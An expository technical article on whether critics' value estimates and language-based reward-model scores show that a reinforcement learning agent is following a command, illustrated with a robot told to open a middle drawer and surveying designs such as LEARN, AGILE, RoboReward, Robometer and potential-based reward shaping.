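# Value estimates and language rewards as evidence that a reinforcement learning agent is following a command

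## What the signals are and what they are asked to show

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and over many attempts learns to favour the actions that bring in more reward. Many agents now also take a command in ordinary language, such as "put the cup on the shelf" for a household robot, and somebody then has to judge whether the agent is following it. Two numbers are available for this at every step: the agent's own estimate of the reward still to come, and a score from a separate model that compares the agent's behaviour with the command. Both are easy to record, but it is much less clear what they are evidence of.

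### The drawer robot

A robot arm in front of a cabinet is given the command "open the middle drawer". The middle drawer is shut, and the upper drawer is already partly open. As the arm moves, a score on the observer's screen rises from 0.1 at the start to 0.3 when the gripper reaches a handle, 0.6 as a drawer slides out, and 0.8 at the end. The observer has to decide what that rise shows.

The scene comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which set it up in a physics simulator and again, at full scale, around a physical arm. The curve is imaginary, since *CriticHack* used one score per episode, taken from the last camera frame. In the simulator, an episode is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A wrong-object failure is an episode in which the agent does the requested action to an object the command did not name. Here, that means the middle drawer falls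 short of 54 mm while the upper one opens more than 20 mm beyond its starting position. Any other unsuccessful episode is classed as an "other" failure. These labels use drawer positions supplied by the simulator. The scoring models receive only camera images and the command, and in this experiment one of them scored wrong-drawer episodes nearly as high as successes.

Luo and colleagues' robots choose their movements from camera images and joint readings, and only the scoring model receives the command. It makes little sense to ask whether a robot follows a command it never receives, so we will change the example and assume from here on that the robot receives it too.

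### The vocabulary

At each time step t, the world is in a state s_t, which includes the position of each drawer, the angles of the arm's joints, and whether the gripper is holding anything. The agent usually sees only part of the state, called its observation, but the formulas below follow a common simplification and write s for both. The action a_t is what the agent does next. The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a | s, c), which assigns a probability to each action given the state s and the command c. An episode is one complete attempt. In the simulated drawer task, an episode lasts 300 control steps, and the policy makes 75 decisions, each of which produces four small movements.

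The reward r_t is a single number per step. For a command, the simplest version is 1 when the agent fulfils it and 0 at all other times. What the agent learns to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to one 17 steps away.

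Two averages of this return matter for everything that follows:

V(s, c) = E[ G_t | s_t = s, command c ]

Q(s, a, c) = E[ G_t | s_t = s, a_t = a, command c ]

E stands for the average over all the ways the episode might continue if the agent follows its policy. V, the value, is how well the agent does on average from this state under this command. Q, the action value, is how well it does on average if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. When the gripper hovers between two handles, there is one V but at least two Qs, one for reaching up and one for reaching towards the middle. The advantage of an action, Q − V, is how much better or worse it is than what the agent does on average.

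Nobody can observe these averages directly, so the agent has to approximate them. An actor-critic agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which learns from earlier episodes to estimate future reward. Many agents use the critic only during training. The critic's prediction for a given state and command is the value estimate, and the sequence of these estimates over one episode is a trace.

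Discounting alone can make a trace rise. Suppose a robot is certain to open the right drawer on the last of its 75 decisions, and γ is 0.99. Its value is 0.99⁷⁵, or about 0.47, with 75 steps to go, and 0.86 with 15 to go. The value rises because the reward is closer, even though the chance of success has not changed.

The other number comes from a reward model, which is separate from both actor and critic and scores behaviour against a command. *TOPReward* (2026), for instance, takes the video so far and the instruction, and uses the probability that a pretrained video-language model assigns to the task being complete. *Event2Reward* (2026) instead estimates progress from 0 to 1, and its estimate can stay level while the robot is stuck and fall when the robot undoes what it had achieved. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean that the task is 60% complete, or that there is a 60% chance it is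 finished. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists other meanings such a score can have, including value, similarity to the goal and distance from it.

A language reward is the per-step number that a designer derives from the reward model's score. It is auxiliary when the designer adds it to the task's own reward:

R_total = R_task + λ R_language

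The weight λ sets how much the language reward counts. With λ = 0.5, a step with a task reward of 0 and a reward of 0.04 from the reward model has a total reward of 0.02. The formula comes, in slightly different notation, from *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019).

A critic trained on the summed reward R_total predicts the return from that sum. If the reward model gives reward for opening any drawer, the critic can correctly predict a high return while the gripper is on the upper handle.

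### Four claims behind one rising curve

Someone who watches the score climb from 0.1 to 0.8 is likely to conclude that the robot is fulfilling the command, that it can still do so, that it is pursuing the command, and that the score explains why the robot moved as it did. If the command has been fulfilled, it was possible to fulfil, but otherwise none of these claims follows from another.

Whether the robot is fulfilling the command depends on the task state, meaning which conditions of the command physically hold at a given moment. The robot fulfils the command if the arm draws the middle drawer out to 60 mm and leaves it there, but not if it pulls the upper drawer 50 mm further and never moves the middle one. The score may climb just as steadily in both episodes, because in both a gripper closes on a handle and a drawer slides out. If the arm opens the middle drawer to 60 mm and then knocks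 it back to 30 mm, the condition holds for a while, but the episode still counts as a failure under a rule based on the final position. The command doesn't specify how far the drawer must open, and Luo and colleagues used thresholds of 54 mm in the simulator and 6 cm on the physical robot, so an observer should fix the threshold before looking at any scores.

Whether the command can still be fulfilled depends on what could happen next. Suppose the robot was told to open the middle drawer but has opened the upper one by decision 30. The episode looks like a failure so far, but the middle drawer is free and 45 decisions remain, so the robot could still open it if it let go now. By decision 73, with the gripper still on the upper handle, it no longer has time. The value estimate V(s, c) is an average over what this particular agent would do. A robot that never lets go of a handle once it has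 grasped one has a low value at decision 30, where a better robot in the same position would have a high one. A low estimate may therefore reflect the agent's behavior more than the state of the cabinet.

Pursuing a command means choosing actions because they serve it, and an agent can do that and still fail. A robot told to open the middle drawer might reach for the handle and slip off repeatedly until time runs out. If it reaches for the upper handle when the command names the upper drawer, then it was pursuing the command in its failed attempt too. Another robot might open the middle drawer perfectly but would have done so under any command, because its training contained only middle drawers. It fulfils the command by accident and is not pursuing it. The same is true of the policies in the drawer experiment, which do not receive the command as an input, so their successes are real but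 are not evidence of pursuit.

Wrong-object failures have the same ambiguity. A robot that pulls the upper drawer may have mistaken it for the middle one, or the word "middle" may have had no effect on what it did. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the robot would have done under a different command. An episode contains only one command, so a single trace cannot show which happened, even if it rises smoothly.

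The last claim, that the number explains the action, is about what happens inside the agent. It is true of a robot that computes Q for a few candidate movements at every decision and carries out the one with the highest value. If Q is 0.7 for the upper handle and 0.6 for the middle one, the arm goes to the upper handle, and swapping the two values would send it to the middle one. The claim is false of an actor-critic robot that uses only its actor after training. The actor chooses movements from the images and the command, and an observer can run the critic alongside it to plot a curve, or switch the critic off, without changing any movement. A reward model that scores the video afterwards does not affect the movements either. The critic helped shape the actor during training, so it may well help explain how the robot acquired its habits, but its value at decision 12 does not explain why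 the arm went up then.

### Why anyone wants such numbers

In a simulator, one can and should check the drawer directly, but elsewhere the task's own reward may be unavailable when it is needed. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that this sometimes happens at test time, and that wider use of instruction-following agents requires an automatic way to tell whether they have completed the task.

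During training, the reward usually exists but is often sparse, meaning zero at almost every step. If an agent receives 1 for an open drawer and 0 for everything else, it can't learn from the reward which of its failed attempts came close. Zhang and colleagues observe that a success signal at the end of an episode cannot distinguish a robot that is advancing from one that has stalled or is undoing its own work. Auxiliary language rewards can provide more frequent feedback. Goyal and colleagues tested one on 15 tasks in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the task reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Over 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward completed an average of 1,529 successful episodes, compared with 903 for agents without it. This is good evidence that the signal speeds up learning, but weaker evidence that a high score means the agent is following the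 instruction, because a signal can help an agent learn on average and still be wrong about a particular episode.

Labelling every episode by hand would also take a lot of work. One training run in the drawer experiment has 5,040 episodes. At half a minute of video each, a person would need 42 hours to label them, and the study has dozens of runs. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue more generally, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, that human feedback on every interaction is usually impractical because these agents need so many interactions. But Luo and colleagues consider it feasible for a person to label a single pass of 120 to 512 episodes, and a sample of that size is enough to start checking a score against what happened to the drawers.

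Leike and colleagues also distinguish failures of the policy from failures of the reward model. In the cabinet example, if the upper drawer opens and the score stays low, the reward model scored the episode correctly and the policy is at fault. If the upper drawer opens and the score is high, the reward model is wrong about this episode, whether or not the policy is also at fault.

### The order of work

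An observer who wants an answer that will stand up can proceed as follows.

1. Choose a signal. Write down what its number stands for and, for a value estimate, which reward it forecasts.
2. Compare commands. Compute the signal again for the same behaviour under an alternative command, that is, another instruction the robot could carry out in the same scene, such as "open the upper drawer". If the number barely moves when the drawer's name changes, it is poor evidence about which drawer the robot was after.
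3. Examine the actions. Give the robot the alternative command from the same starting position and see whether the arm goes somewhere else.
4. Validate the signal against the task state, on a set of episodes that includes wrong-object failures as well as the easy cases where nothing opens.
5. Test the explanation. Change the number or remove it, and see whether the action changes.
6. Reach a verdict on each of the four claims separately. For the robot at the cabinet, that might be "yes" for fulfilment, on the strength of a ruler, and "unknown" for pursuit, because nobody tried a second command.

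## How a language reward scores each step

The first step in that order of work was to choose a signal and write down what its number stands for. For a language reward, this depends on the reward model's design. Some models count the agent's actions, some score a single picture of the scene, and most recent ones process video. This matters for the drawer robot because some designs receive almost no information about which drawer opened, and more training data can't make up for that.

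### From actions to a score

The language reward that Goyal and colleagues tested on Montezuma's Revenge comes from their model, LEARN. Newer designs have surpassed it, but it is simple enough to explain in full.

In the game, the agent moves a figure through rooms of ladders, ropes and skulls by choosing one of 18 actions at each time step. LEARN receives an action-frequency vector, a list of 18 numbers that gives the fraction of time steps the agent has spent on each action. If the agent has gone down seven times, left twice and jumped once, the vector contains 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for those actions and 0 for the other fifteen.

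For training data, Goyal and colleagues cut 20 recordings of people playing the game into 2,708 three-second clips. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk what they would say to get a friend to play that way. After discarding useless answers such as "Good game!", they had 6,870 descriptions. Many were still poor, such as "ladder dwon and running this away" or just "wait".

They then paired action-frequency vectors with descriptions. The vector and description in a matching pair come from the same clip, while a mismatched pair has either a description from another clip or a random vector. They trained a neural network on 160,000 pairs to output two probabilities that add up to 1: p_R, that the vector and description are related, and p_U, that they are unrelated.

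When an agent trains with LEARN, the network receives the command and the vector f_t of all the agent's actions so far. Its two outputs give a potential, and the potential gives the reward:

φ(f_t) = p_R(f_t) − p_U(f_t)

R_language = γ φ(f_t) − φ(f_(t−1))

The potential φ scores the current situation from −1 ("certainly unrelated") to 1 ("certainly related"). The agent receives only the change in φ from one step to the next, slightly discounted.

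### Why one plots the potential

Suppose an agent follows its command from start to finish, and φ stays at 0.8 throughout. With γ = 0.99, the language reward for each step is

0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008

So the agent receives a small penalty at every step for following the command. An agent that ignores the command just as consistently, with φ stuck at −0.8, receives +0.008 per step. Large rewards and penalties occur only when φ changes. A rise from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a reward of 0.592, and a fall back to 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.602.

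To judge whether the agent is following the command, φ is a better quantity to plot than the language reward. A plot of the reward would show a spike and then a line just below zero, which an observer might well misread as the agent giving up on the command. If the log contains only rewards, the observer can rebuild φ from its first value using φ(f_t) = (R_language + φ(f_(t−1))) / γ.

The odd rewards are deliberate. Over T steps, the discounted language rewards add up to γ^T φ(f_T) − φ(f_0), because the intermediate terms cancel. After 300 steps γ^T is about 0.05, so the agent gains very little by keeping φ high. Goyal and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the task reward alone stays optimal when this language reward is added, although the addition changes what a critic learns to predict. Designers can also use a newer model's progress score as a potential, and the same advice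 about plotting applies.

φ also becomes sluggish as an episode goes on, because f_t averages over all the actions so far. After 99 actions, the hundredth can change each fraction by at most 0.01. An agent that followed its command for most of an episode and then abandoned it could keep a high φ for quite a while.

### What LEARN's reward tracked

Goyal and colleagues collected three descriptions of each of their 15 tasks and trained ten agents per description. The language reward significantly sped up learning on 11 tasks, made no significant difference on three and slowed learning on one.

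They also checked what the reward was responding to. Over each training run, they computed the rank correlation between LEARN's output and the fraction of time the agent had spent on each action. A value near 1 means that the output rose with the action, and a value near −1 means that it fell. These are some of the results:

| Command | Down | Left | Right | Jump | Jump-left | Jump-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
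| "climb down the ladder" | 0.07 | −0.55 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.56 | −0.57 |
| "go to the left and then go down the ladder" | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.31 | −0.26 | −0.04 | −0.34 |
| "move to the left and go under the skulls" | −0.63 | 0.27 | −0.48 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.52 |
| "Jump once then down" | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.13 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The pattern for "climb down the ladder" is roughly what one would hope for. The output was almost unrelated to going down but fell with every other common action, so the reward steered the agent mainly by discouraging wrong moves.

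The second and third commands describe the same task, but only one mentions going down. The correlation with "down" changes from 0.36 to −0.63 between them, which is decent evidence that the wording affected the score. It isn't conclusive, because each command had its own training runs and the agents may have behaved differently.

"Jump once then down" comes from the task on which the language reward slowed learning. The score rose as much when the agent moved left, which the command doesn't mention, as when it went down, and hardly changed with a plain jump. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the word "jump" caused the problem. Players often jump while moving sideways, and people describe jumps to the left, to the right and on the spot in much the same words.

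Goyal and colleagues also added random noise to the score φ on one task. Even with considerable noise, agents with the language reward learned faster than agents without it.

The action-frequency vector also loses information that no training could restore. It doesn't record the order of actions, so jumping and then going down gives the same vector as going down and then jumping. It doesn't identify objects either, because LEARN receives no information about the state. Goyal and colleagues think actions were enough in their game because most of its objects allow only one kind of interaction. But a robot opening a cabinet pulls every drawer the same way, so the vectors for the upper and middle drawers would differ only by a few upward movements of the arm.

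### Scoring the state instead

A reward model can avoid this problem by scoring the result. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes AGILE, a system built around a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability D(c, s) that state s is a goal state for command c. The agent receives a reward of 1 when D is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An observer should record D itself, since the reward is the same for 0.51 and 0.99.

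The discriminator's positive examples are commands paired with pictures of the finished result. Its negative examples are states that the agent reaches while trying to carry out the command. As the agent improves, more of these states are successes wrongly labeled as negatives. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the agent's states by the discriminator's score and discard the highest-scoring ones. In their main task, moving blocks around a small grid, they got the best results by keeping only the lowest 25% as negatives.

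If our robot's discriminator mistakes an open upper drawer for an open middle one, it gives that state a high D, and the filter may then remove the example that would have corrected the mistake. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that discarding too many examples can deprive the discriminator of its most informative negatives.

On the grid, the discriminator's accuracy peaked at 99.5%, but early in training 20–50% of its rewards were false positives. Bahdanau and colleagues think these errors may have helped the agent get started. A score from AGILE therefore means little without knowing which stage of training the discriminator came from. The discriminator also needs many examples. With 8,000 goal states the agent succeeded 60% of the time, and the best results took more than 100,000.

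Another design places commands and states in a shared space. *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (Waytowich, Barton and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a small task in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the agent has to build as many marines as it can. One network turns the command into a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for the game state. Training moves the two embeddings closer together when the command and state match, and further apart when they don't. The agent works through five commands in order, from "select a worker unit" to "train a marine unit". When the distance between the current state and the current command falls below a threshold, the agent receives a bonus and moves on to the next command.

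The bonus worked well for training. Agents with it built over 30 marines per game, compared with about five without it, and still built 25–30 when the commands used new wording, such as "construct" for "build". The bonuses are less reliable as a record of what happened. With the threshold set at 0.5, the model in *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (Waytowich, Barton and colleagues, 2019) classified 80.4% of held-out examples correctly. In some of the visible errors, it confused building a barracks with building a supply depot, which look very similar in the game. A false match also has lasting effects, because the agent moves on to the next command too early.

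Waytowich and colleagues could label their 150,000 training examples automatically, using hand-written rules that detect, for instance, when a new supply depot appears on the screen. A designer without such rules can use a model that has already learned to match pictures with text. CLIP, the best known, learned from pairs of images and captions to give each image an embedding close to that of its caption. The reward model then needs no further training. It scores each step by the similarity between the current camera frame and the command.

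Scoring each frame on its own has an obvious weakness, which is that the score ignores what came before. Ziakas and Russo (2025) point out in *VITA* that a similarity score can't separate states that look alike but occur at different stages of a task, such as folding and unfolding a shirt. A half-open drawer gets the same score whether the robot is opening or closing it. Ziakas and Russo keep CLIP's embeddings but add a small module that updates its parameters at every frame, so the parameters carry a record of earlier frames. The score at frame 50 then depends on the previous 49, and an observer has to run the model from the start of the episode.

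### Prompted and trained vision-language models

Most current reward models start from a vision-language model, which takes images or video along with text. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that draw on CLIP or later general-purpose vision-language models.

The easiest approach is to prompt an existing model, as TOPReward does. This needs no robot data, so it is a natural first choice for a new task. GVL also prompts a model, asking for a completion percentage for each frame, but it shuffles the frames first. Ziakas and Russo explain that these models learned from videos in chronological order and tend to produce scores that rise whatever happens in the video.

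The alternative is to train the model on robot videos. The main difficulty is finding failures, because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) create failures and partial successes by pairing successful videos with different commands. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the command is "clean the pot on the stove", and a partial success when the command is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short, before the task is finished. Together with real failures from another dataset, this gave them 45,072 training examples, which they used to train models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

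RoboReward gives one grade for the whole episode, based on how it ends:

1. No change relevant to the goal
2. A small but insufficient change
3. Good progress, but with major requirements violated
4. One minor requirement missing
5. All requirements satisfied

Lee and colleagues chose grades after finding in simulation that agents learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success-or-failure score. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to apply consistently.

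The scale is somewhat ambiguous when the robot opens the wrong drawer. If it opens the upper drawer when told to open the middle one, a strict reader would give it a 1 because nothing has happened to the middle drawer, while a lenient reader might give it a 3 because it has opened a drawer but violated a major requirement. An observer should decide which reading to use before looking at any grades. RoboReward produces only one grade per video, so getting a trace requires grading progressively longer clips from the same episode.

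### Robometer, step by step

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model that scores every frame. (They are a different group from the survey's.) It starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and has three outputs:

- progress, a number from 0 to 1 for each frame
- success, a probability for each frame that the task is complete
- preference, a single judgement of which of two videos better satisfies the command.

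The input begins with the command, followed by eight frames from the first video. A marker follows each frame, and the model computes progress and success from its internal state at that marker. Each marker has access only to the current and earlier frames, so the score at frame 5 can't depend on how the episode ends. If there is a second video, its eight frames come next, and the model computes the preference at a final marker with access to both videos. Both videos have the same number of frames, so their length can't indicate which is better.

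For a successful demonstration, the training target for progress at frame t out of T is t/T, so it measures elapsed time. With eight frames, the targets are 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1. If a demonstrator spends half the video moving the gripper to the handle, the target reaches 0.5 before the drawer has moved, so a progress score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the drawer is half open. The target for success is 0 until the last frame, where it becomes 1.

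The model spreads probability over ten intervals of progress between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of that distribution. A score near 0.5 can mean that the model puts nearly all the probability in the middle, or that it splits the probability between values near 0 (nothing done) and near 1 (finished). A model that can't detect which drawer is open might produce the second pattern, so the ten probabilities are worth saving along with the score.

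A model trained only on successful demonstrations could do well by giving later frames higher scores. Liang and colleagues add three kinds of training pair to prevent this:

- A successful video and a failed one for the same command. The model learns to prefer the success, and nobody has to decide how much progress the failure made.
- Two videos made for different commands. The model receives one of the commands and learns to prefer the video that belongs to it. The other video gets a progress target of 0 at every frame, however competent the robot looks.
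- A successful video and a version of it that partly runs backwards. The progress targets fall during the reversed part.

The pairs with different commands should teach the model to tell drawers apart. But most of these pairs probably differ in far more than the position of a drawer, because Liang and colleagues draw them from a dataset of over a million robot and human episodes. A model can learn to reject a video of towel folding under the command "open the middle drawer" without learning what "middle" means.

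Scoring our robot at each of its 75 decisions would require running Robometer 75 times. Each run samples eight frames from the video up to that point, always including the first and the current one. In a long episode, a brief event can fall between the sampled frames. Robometer also has no information about forces, so a weak grip on the handle doesn't affect the score until the gripper visibly slips.

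### Five questions a score can answer

The survey by Liang and colleagues sorts reward models into five families by what each one measures. The earlier example of the robot that opens the middle drawer to 60 mm and then knocks it back to 30 mm illustrates the difference.

An outcome model indicates whether the task is done, or whether it is going to fail. Its output should change from yes to no when the drawer slides back. RoboReward is an outcome model, and AGILE would also fit, although it is too old for the survey. An absolute progress model estimates how far along the task is, so its score should fall when the drawer slides back but stay above zero. The survey puts image-text similarity, GVL and TOPReward in this family.

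A relative model indicates which of two things is better. Robo-Dopamine, for example, compares an earlier state with a later one and returns a number between −1 and 1, which should be negative here.

Temporal value models estimate which stage the robot has reached and how well the task is likely to go from there. Some estimate the remaining time. RynnValue, for example, predicts the number of seconds until completion, so a slow robot gets a worse score than a fast one in the same position. Others estimate future reward, as a critic does. If the robot usually manages to reopen the drawer, their score may hardly change when the drawer slides back. The score would be a correct estimate of future reward, but it would mislead somebody who wants to know whether the drawer is open.

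Hybrid models measure several things at once. Robometer, for example, reports progress, success and preference separately. LEARN fits none of the five families, because it measures whether the agent's actions so far resemble the words of the command.

The right family depends on how the score will be used. To pick the best of several finished episodes, an observer needs only their order, so a grade or a preference is enough. Monitoring a robot while it works requires a score that falls when things go wrong. Using the score as a training reward is the most demanding case, because training pushes the agent towards any situation in which the score is too high.

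### Which design for which test

| Design | Test it suits | Input for each score | Examples needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action counts (LEARN) | Does the agent favour the kinds of action the command names? | Command and log of actions | Clips of behaviour with written descriptions |
| Goal-state discriminator (AGILE) | Does the command hold at this moment? | Command and one picture of the state | Many pictures of finished results, plus the agent's own states |
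| Shared embedding (StarCraft II narration) | Which step in a list of commands has the agent just completed? | Current command and two consecutive game states | Matching and mismatched pairs of commands and states |
| Image-text similarity (CLIP) | Does the score change between commands whose results look clearly different? | Command and one camera frame | None |
| Prompted vision-language model (GVL, TOPReward) | Roughly how far has the robot got on a task for which there is no data? | Command and video | None |
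| End-of-episode grade (RoboReward) | Which finished episodes succeeded, and which came close? | Command and video of the whole episode | Graded videos, including successes paired with the wrong command |
| Progress per frame (Robometer) | When did the robot stall or undo its work? | Command and video so far | Successful demonstrations, videos under the wrong command, reversed videos |
| Preference (Robometer) | Which of two attempts fits the command better, and does the answer change with the command? | Command and two videos | Pairs of videos in which one is known to be better |
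| Time remaining (RynnValue) | Is the robot on course to finish in time? | Command and video so far | Videos with timestamps |

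## What the agent's own value estimate measures

A reward model scores what the robot has done so far, while the agent's value estimate forecasts the reward still to come. That forecast depends on how the arm will be controlled from then on. A critic's estimate roughly reflects how the arm was controlled in its training data, which isn't always how the robot being observed will control it.

### Two ways to train a critic

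The most direct method, called Monte Carlo, is to wait until an episode ends, work out the return G_t that followed each step, and move the critic's prediction V̂(s_t, c) closer to it. (The hat marks an estimate, as opposed to the true average V.) Training minimises the average of

(V̂(s_t, c) − G_t)²

The best prediction by this measure is the mean of the observed returns. If the gripper closed on the middle handle in ten earlier episodes and the drawer opened in seven of them, the critic should learn a value of about 0.7 for that state, ignoring discounting.

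Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the end. After each step, it compares the current estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and closes a fraction α of the gap:

V̂(s_t, c) ← V̂(s_t, c) + α [r_t + γ V̂(s_(t+1), c) − V̂(s_t, c)]

Suppose the estimate is 0.50 before the gripper closes on the drawer handle and 0.70 afterwards, with no reward in between. With a discount factor γ = 0.99 and a learning rate α = 0.1, the target is 0.693, and the earlier estimate moves from 0.50 to 0.519 before anyone knows whether the drawer will open.

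Monte Carlo returns are noisy because each one depends on everything that happens in the rest of the episode. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) explains that temporal-difference learning reduces this noise by building on the estimate for the next state. But this also spreads errors. If the estimate for "gripper on handle" is too high, the estimates for all the states leading up to it will rise too. Many training algorithms blend the two methods.

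### Whose future the critic predicts

A Monte Carlo critic predicts the average outcome that followed each state in its data, regardless of who was acting. Suppose the data contain 100 episodes in which the gripper slips off the middle handle. In 60 of them a human operator was controlling the arm and always recovered. In the other 40 the robot was in control and recovered ten times. The critic learns a value of 0.7, but the robot's own chance of recovering from that state is 0.25. The critic has fitted its data correctly, but its value averages over human and robot control, and the robot will be acting alone.

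*ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that learn partly from human interventions, also describes the Monte Carlo critic as an estimate of the average return of the full data buffer, which includes human episodes. Leaving those episodes out isn't a safe way to isolate the robot's own performance, because without them the critic overrated states in which the robot had erased only part of the writing on a board. *V-VLAPS* (2026) collects all its data from one fixed robot policy in simulation, so its value estimate measures that policy alone.

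A critic that estimates action values can learn about the current actor from old recordings, because its temporal-difference target is r_t + γ Q̂(s_(t+1), a′, c), where a′ is the action that the current actor would choose in the next state. This works as long as the data contain actions similar to a′. If they don't, the estimate for a′ is an extrapolation.

The survey of reward models by Liang and colleagues treats a value estimate as partly a measure of the policy. Further training can raise the value of a state even when every drawer is where it was before. A higher value curve after retraining may therefore reflect a better robot rather than a more promising situation.

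### The value function of π∗0.6

A current robotic example is π∗0.6, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls robot arms using camera images and a language command. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025, *π∗0.6*) trained it with a method called RECAP to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The critic is a separate, smaller network that receives the same images and command.

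People label each episode as a success or a failure. Every step before the last gives a reward of −1. The last step gives 0 if the episode succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. There is no discounting, so the return from any step of a successful episode is minus the number of steps left. Amin and colleagues use each task's maximum episode length to scale these returns to between −1 and 0. They divide that range into 201 bins and train the critic, by the Monte Carlo method, to predict which bin the observed return falls into. The value estimate is the mean of the predicted distribution.

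If the drawer task had such a critic and a limit of 75 decisions, a reading of −0.3 could mean certain success in about 22 decisions. It could also mean an 80% chance of success in about nine decisions and a 20% chance of failure, if failures count as −1:

0.8 × (−0.125) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.3

The full distribution distinguishes the two cases, as with Robometer's ten intervals. It has one peak near −0.3 in the first case and two peaks, near −0.125 and −1, in the second.

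Amin and colleagues state that their estimate measures the value of the behaviour in the training data. In the first phase of training, the data are tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. Later phases add the robot's own attempts, and the estimate shifts towards the value of a weighted combination of the demonstrators and the learned policy. They consider this method less optimal than a classic off-policy action-value critic, but accept it because it is simple and reliable.

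RECAP uses the critic to label actions. If ten steps bring the predicted finish 15 steps closer, those steps have an advantage of +5. Actions with an advantage above the task's threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on actions with both labels and receives the positive label when it runs. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) uses the same method for desktop manipulation, including the 201 bins.

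This is good evidence that the critic separates better actions from worse ones often enough to improve a policy. The curves Amin and colleagues show for individual episodes also drop at visible mistakes. But whether a reading of −0.3 is correct for a particular robot in a particular state needs to be checked separately.

### What a high value means

A high value means that the command looks achievable for this policy, but it doesn't show that the policy is pursuing the command. When the robot that opens the middle drawer under any command is told to open the middle drawer, the critic can correctly give 0.9 from the first step. A low value doesn't show a lack of pursuit either, since a robot that reaches for the correct handle every time may often fail because its grip is weak.

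A discounted value also combines the probability of success with the delay before it. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, a value of 0.8 can mean certain success in about 22 steps (0.99²² ≈ 0.80), an 80% chance of immediate success, or something in between, such as a 90% chance of success in 12 steps.

The value estimate depends heavily on the discount factor. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained real robot arms with γ = 0.98 and a limit of 400 steps per episode. At these settings, a value of 0.8 corresponds to certain success 11 steps away. Certain success at the end of a full-length episode has a value of about 0.0003 at the start, so a near-zero estimate early in an episode is no reason to worry.

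An observer can estimate just the probability of success by training a second critic on the same data, with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for success.

### What a potential does to the value

Suppose the designer uses a reward model's score as a potential Φ and pays out its discounted change at each step, as LEARN does. The intermediate terms cancel as they did there, so the discounted language rewards from step t onwards add up to −Φ(s_t), provided the designer sets the potential to zero when the episode ends. This is true of every possible continuation, so it is also true on average:

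V′(s, c) = V(s, c) − Φ(s, c)

Q′(s, a, c) = Q(s, a, c) − Φ(s, c)

V′ and Q′ are the values with the language reward included. Here is what happens over the last four steps of a successful attempt, with γ = 0.9 and a task reward of 1 for the final action:

| Situation | True value V | Potential Φ | Critic's reading V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm approaches the middle drawer | 0.729 | 0.2 | 0.529 |
| Gripper reaches the handle | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
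| Gripper closes on the handle | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Drawer is almost open | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The critic's value estimate falls from 0.529 to 0.1 even though the robot does everything right. This estimate is correct because the agent has already received the rewards for its progress, and the critic predicts only the reward that is left. An observer who plotted V′ would conclude that the attempt was going wrong.

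Adding the potential back to V′ corrects the estimate. At the handle, this gives the true value, 0.31 + 0.5 = 0.81. If the language reward has a weight λ, the amount to add is λΦ. The potential has to come from the version of the reward model in use when the critic was trained. If the designer didn't set the final potential to zero, V′ also contains a leftover term, the average of γ^(T−t) Φ(s_T), where T is the last step. This term is negligible far from the end, but in the last few steps it can be nearly as large as Φ.

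When the language reward is based on a potential, splitting Q′ into a task part and a language part doesn't show which action serves the command, because the language part equals −Φ(s) for every action. When the gripper hovers between two handles, for example, the language part is the same for reaching up as for reaching towards the middle, however good the reward model is. The differences between actions come entirely from the task reward, which is also why the language reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as Goyal and colleagues prove.

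If the designer instead adds the score itself at each step, so that R_total = R_task + λΦ, the added terms no longer cancel. For the last row of the table with λ = 1, finishing the task gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and ends the episode. Holding the drawer just short of open gives 0.9 at every step, which with γ = 0.9 adds up to about 9 if the episode is long enough. The best policy under this reward is therefore never to finish. A critic that predicts 9 for such a robot is accurate, but its prediction is not evidence of whether the drawer will open.

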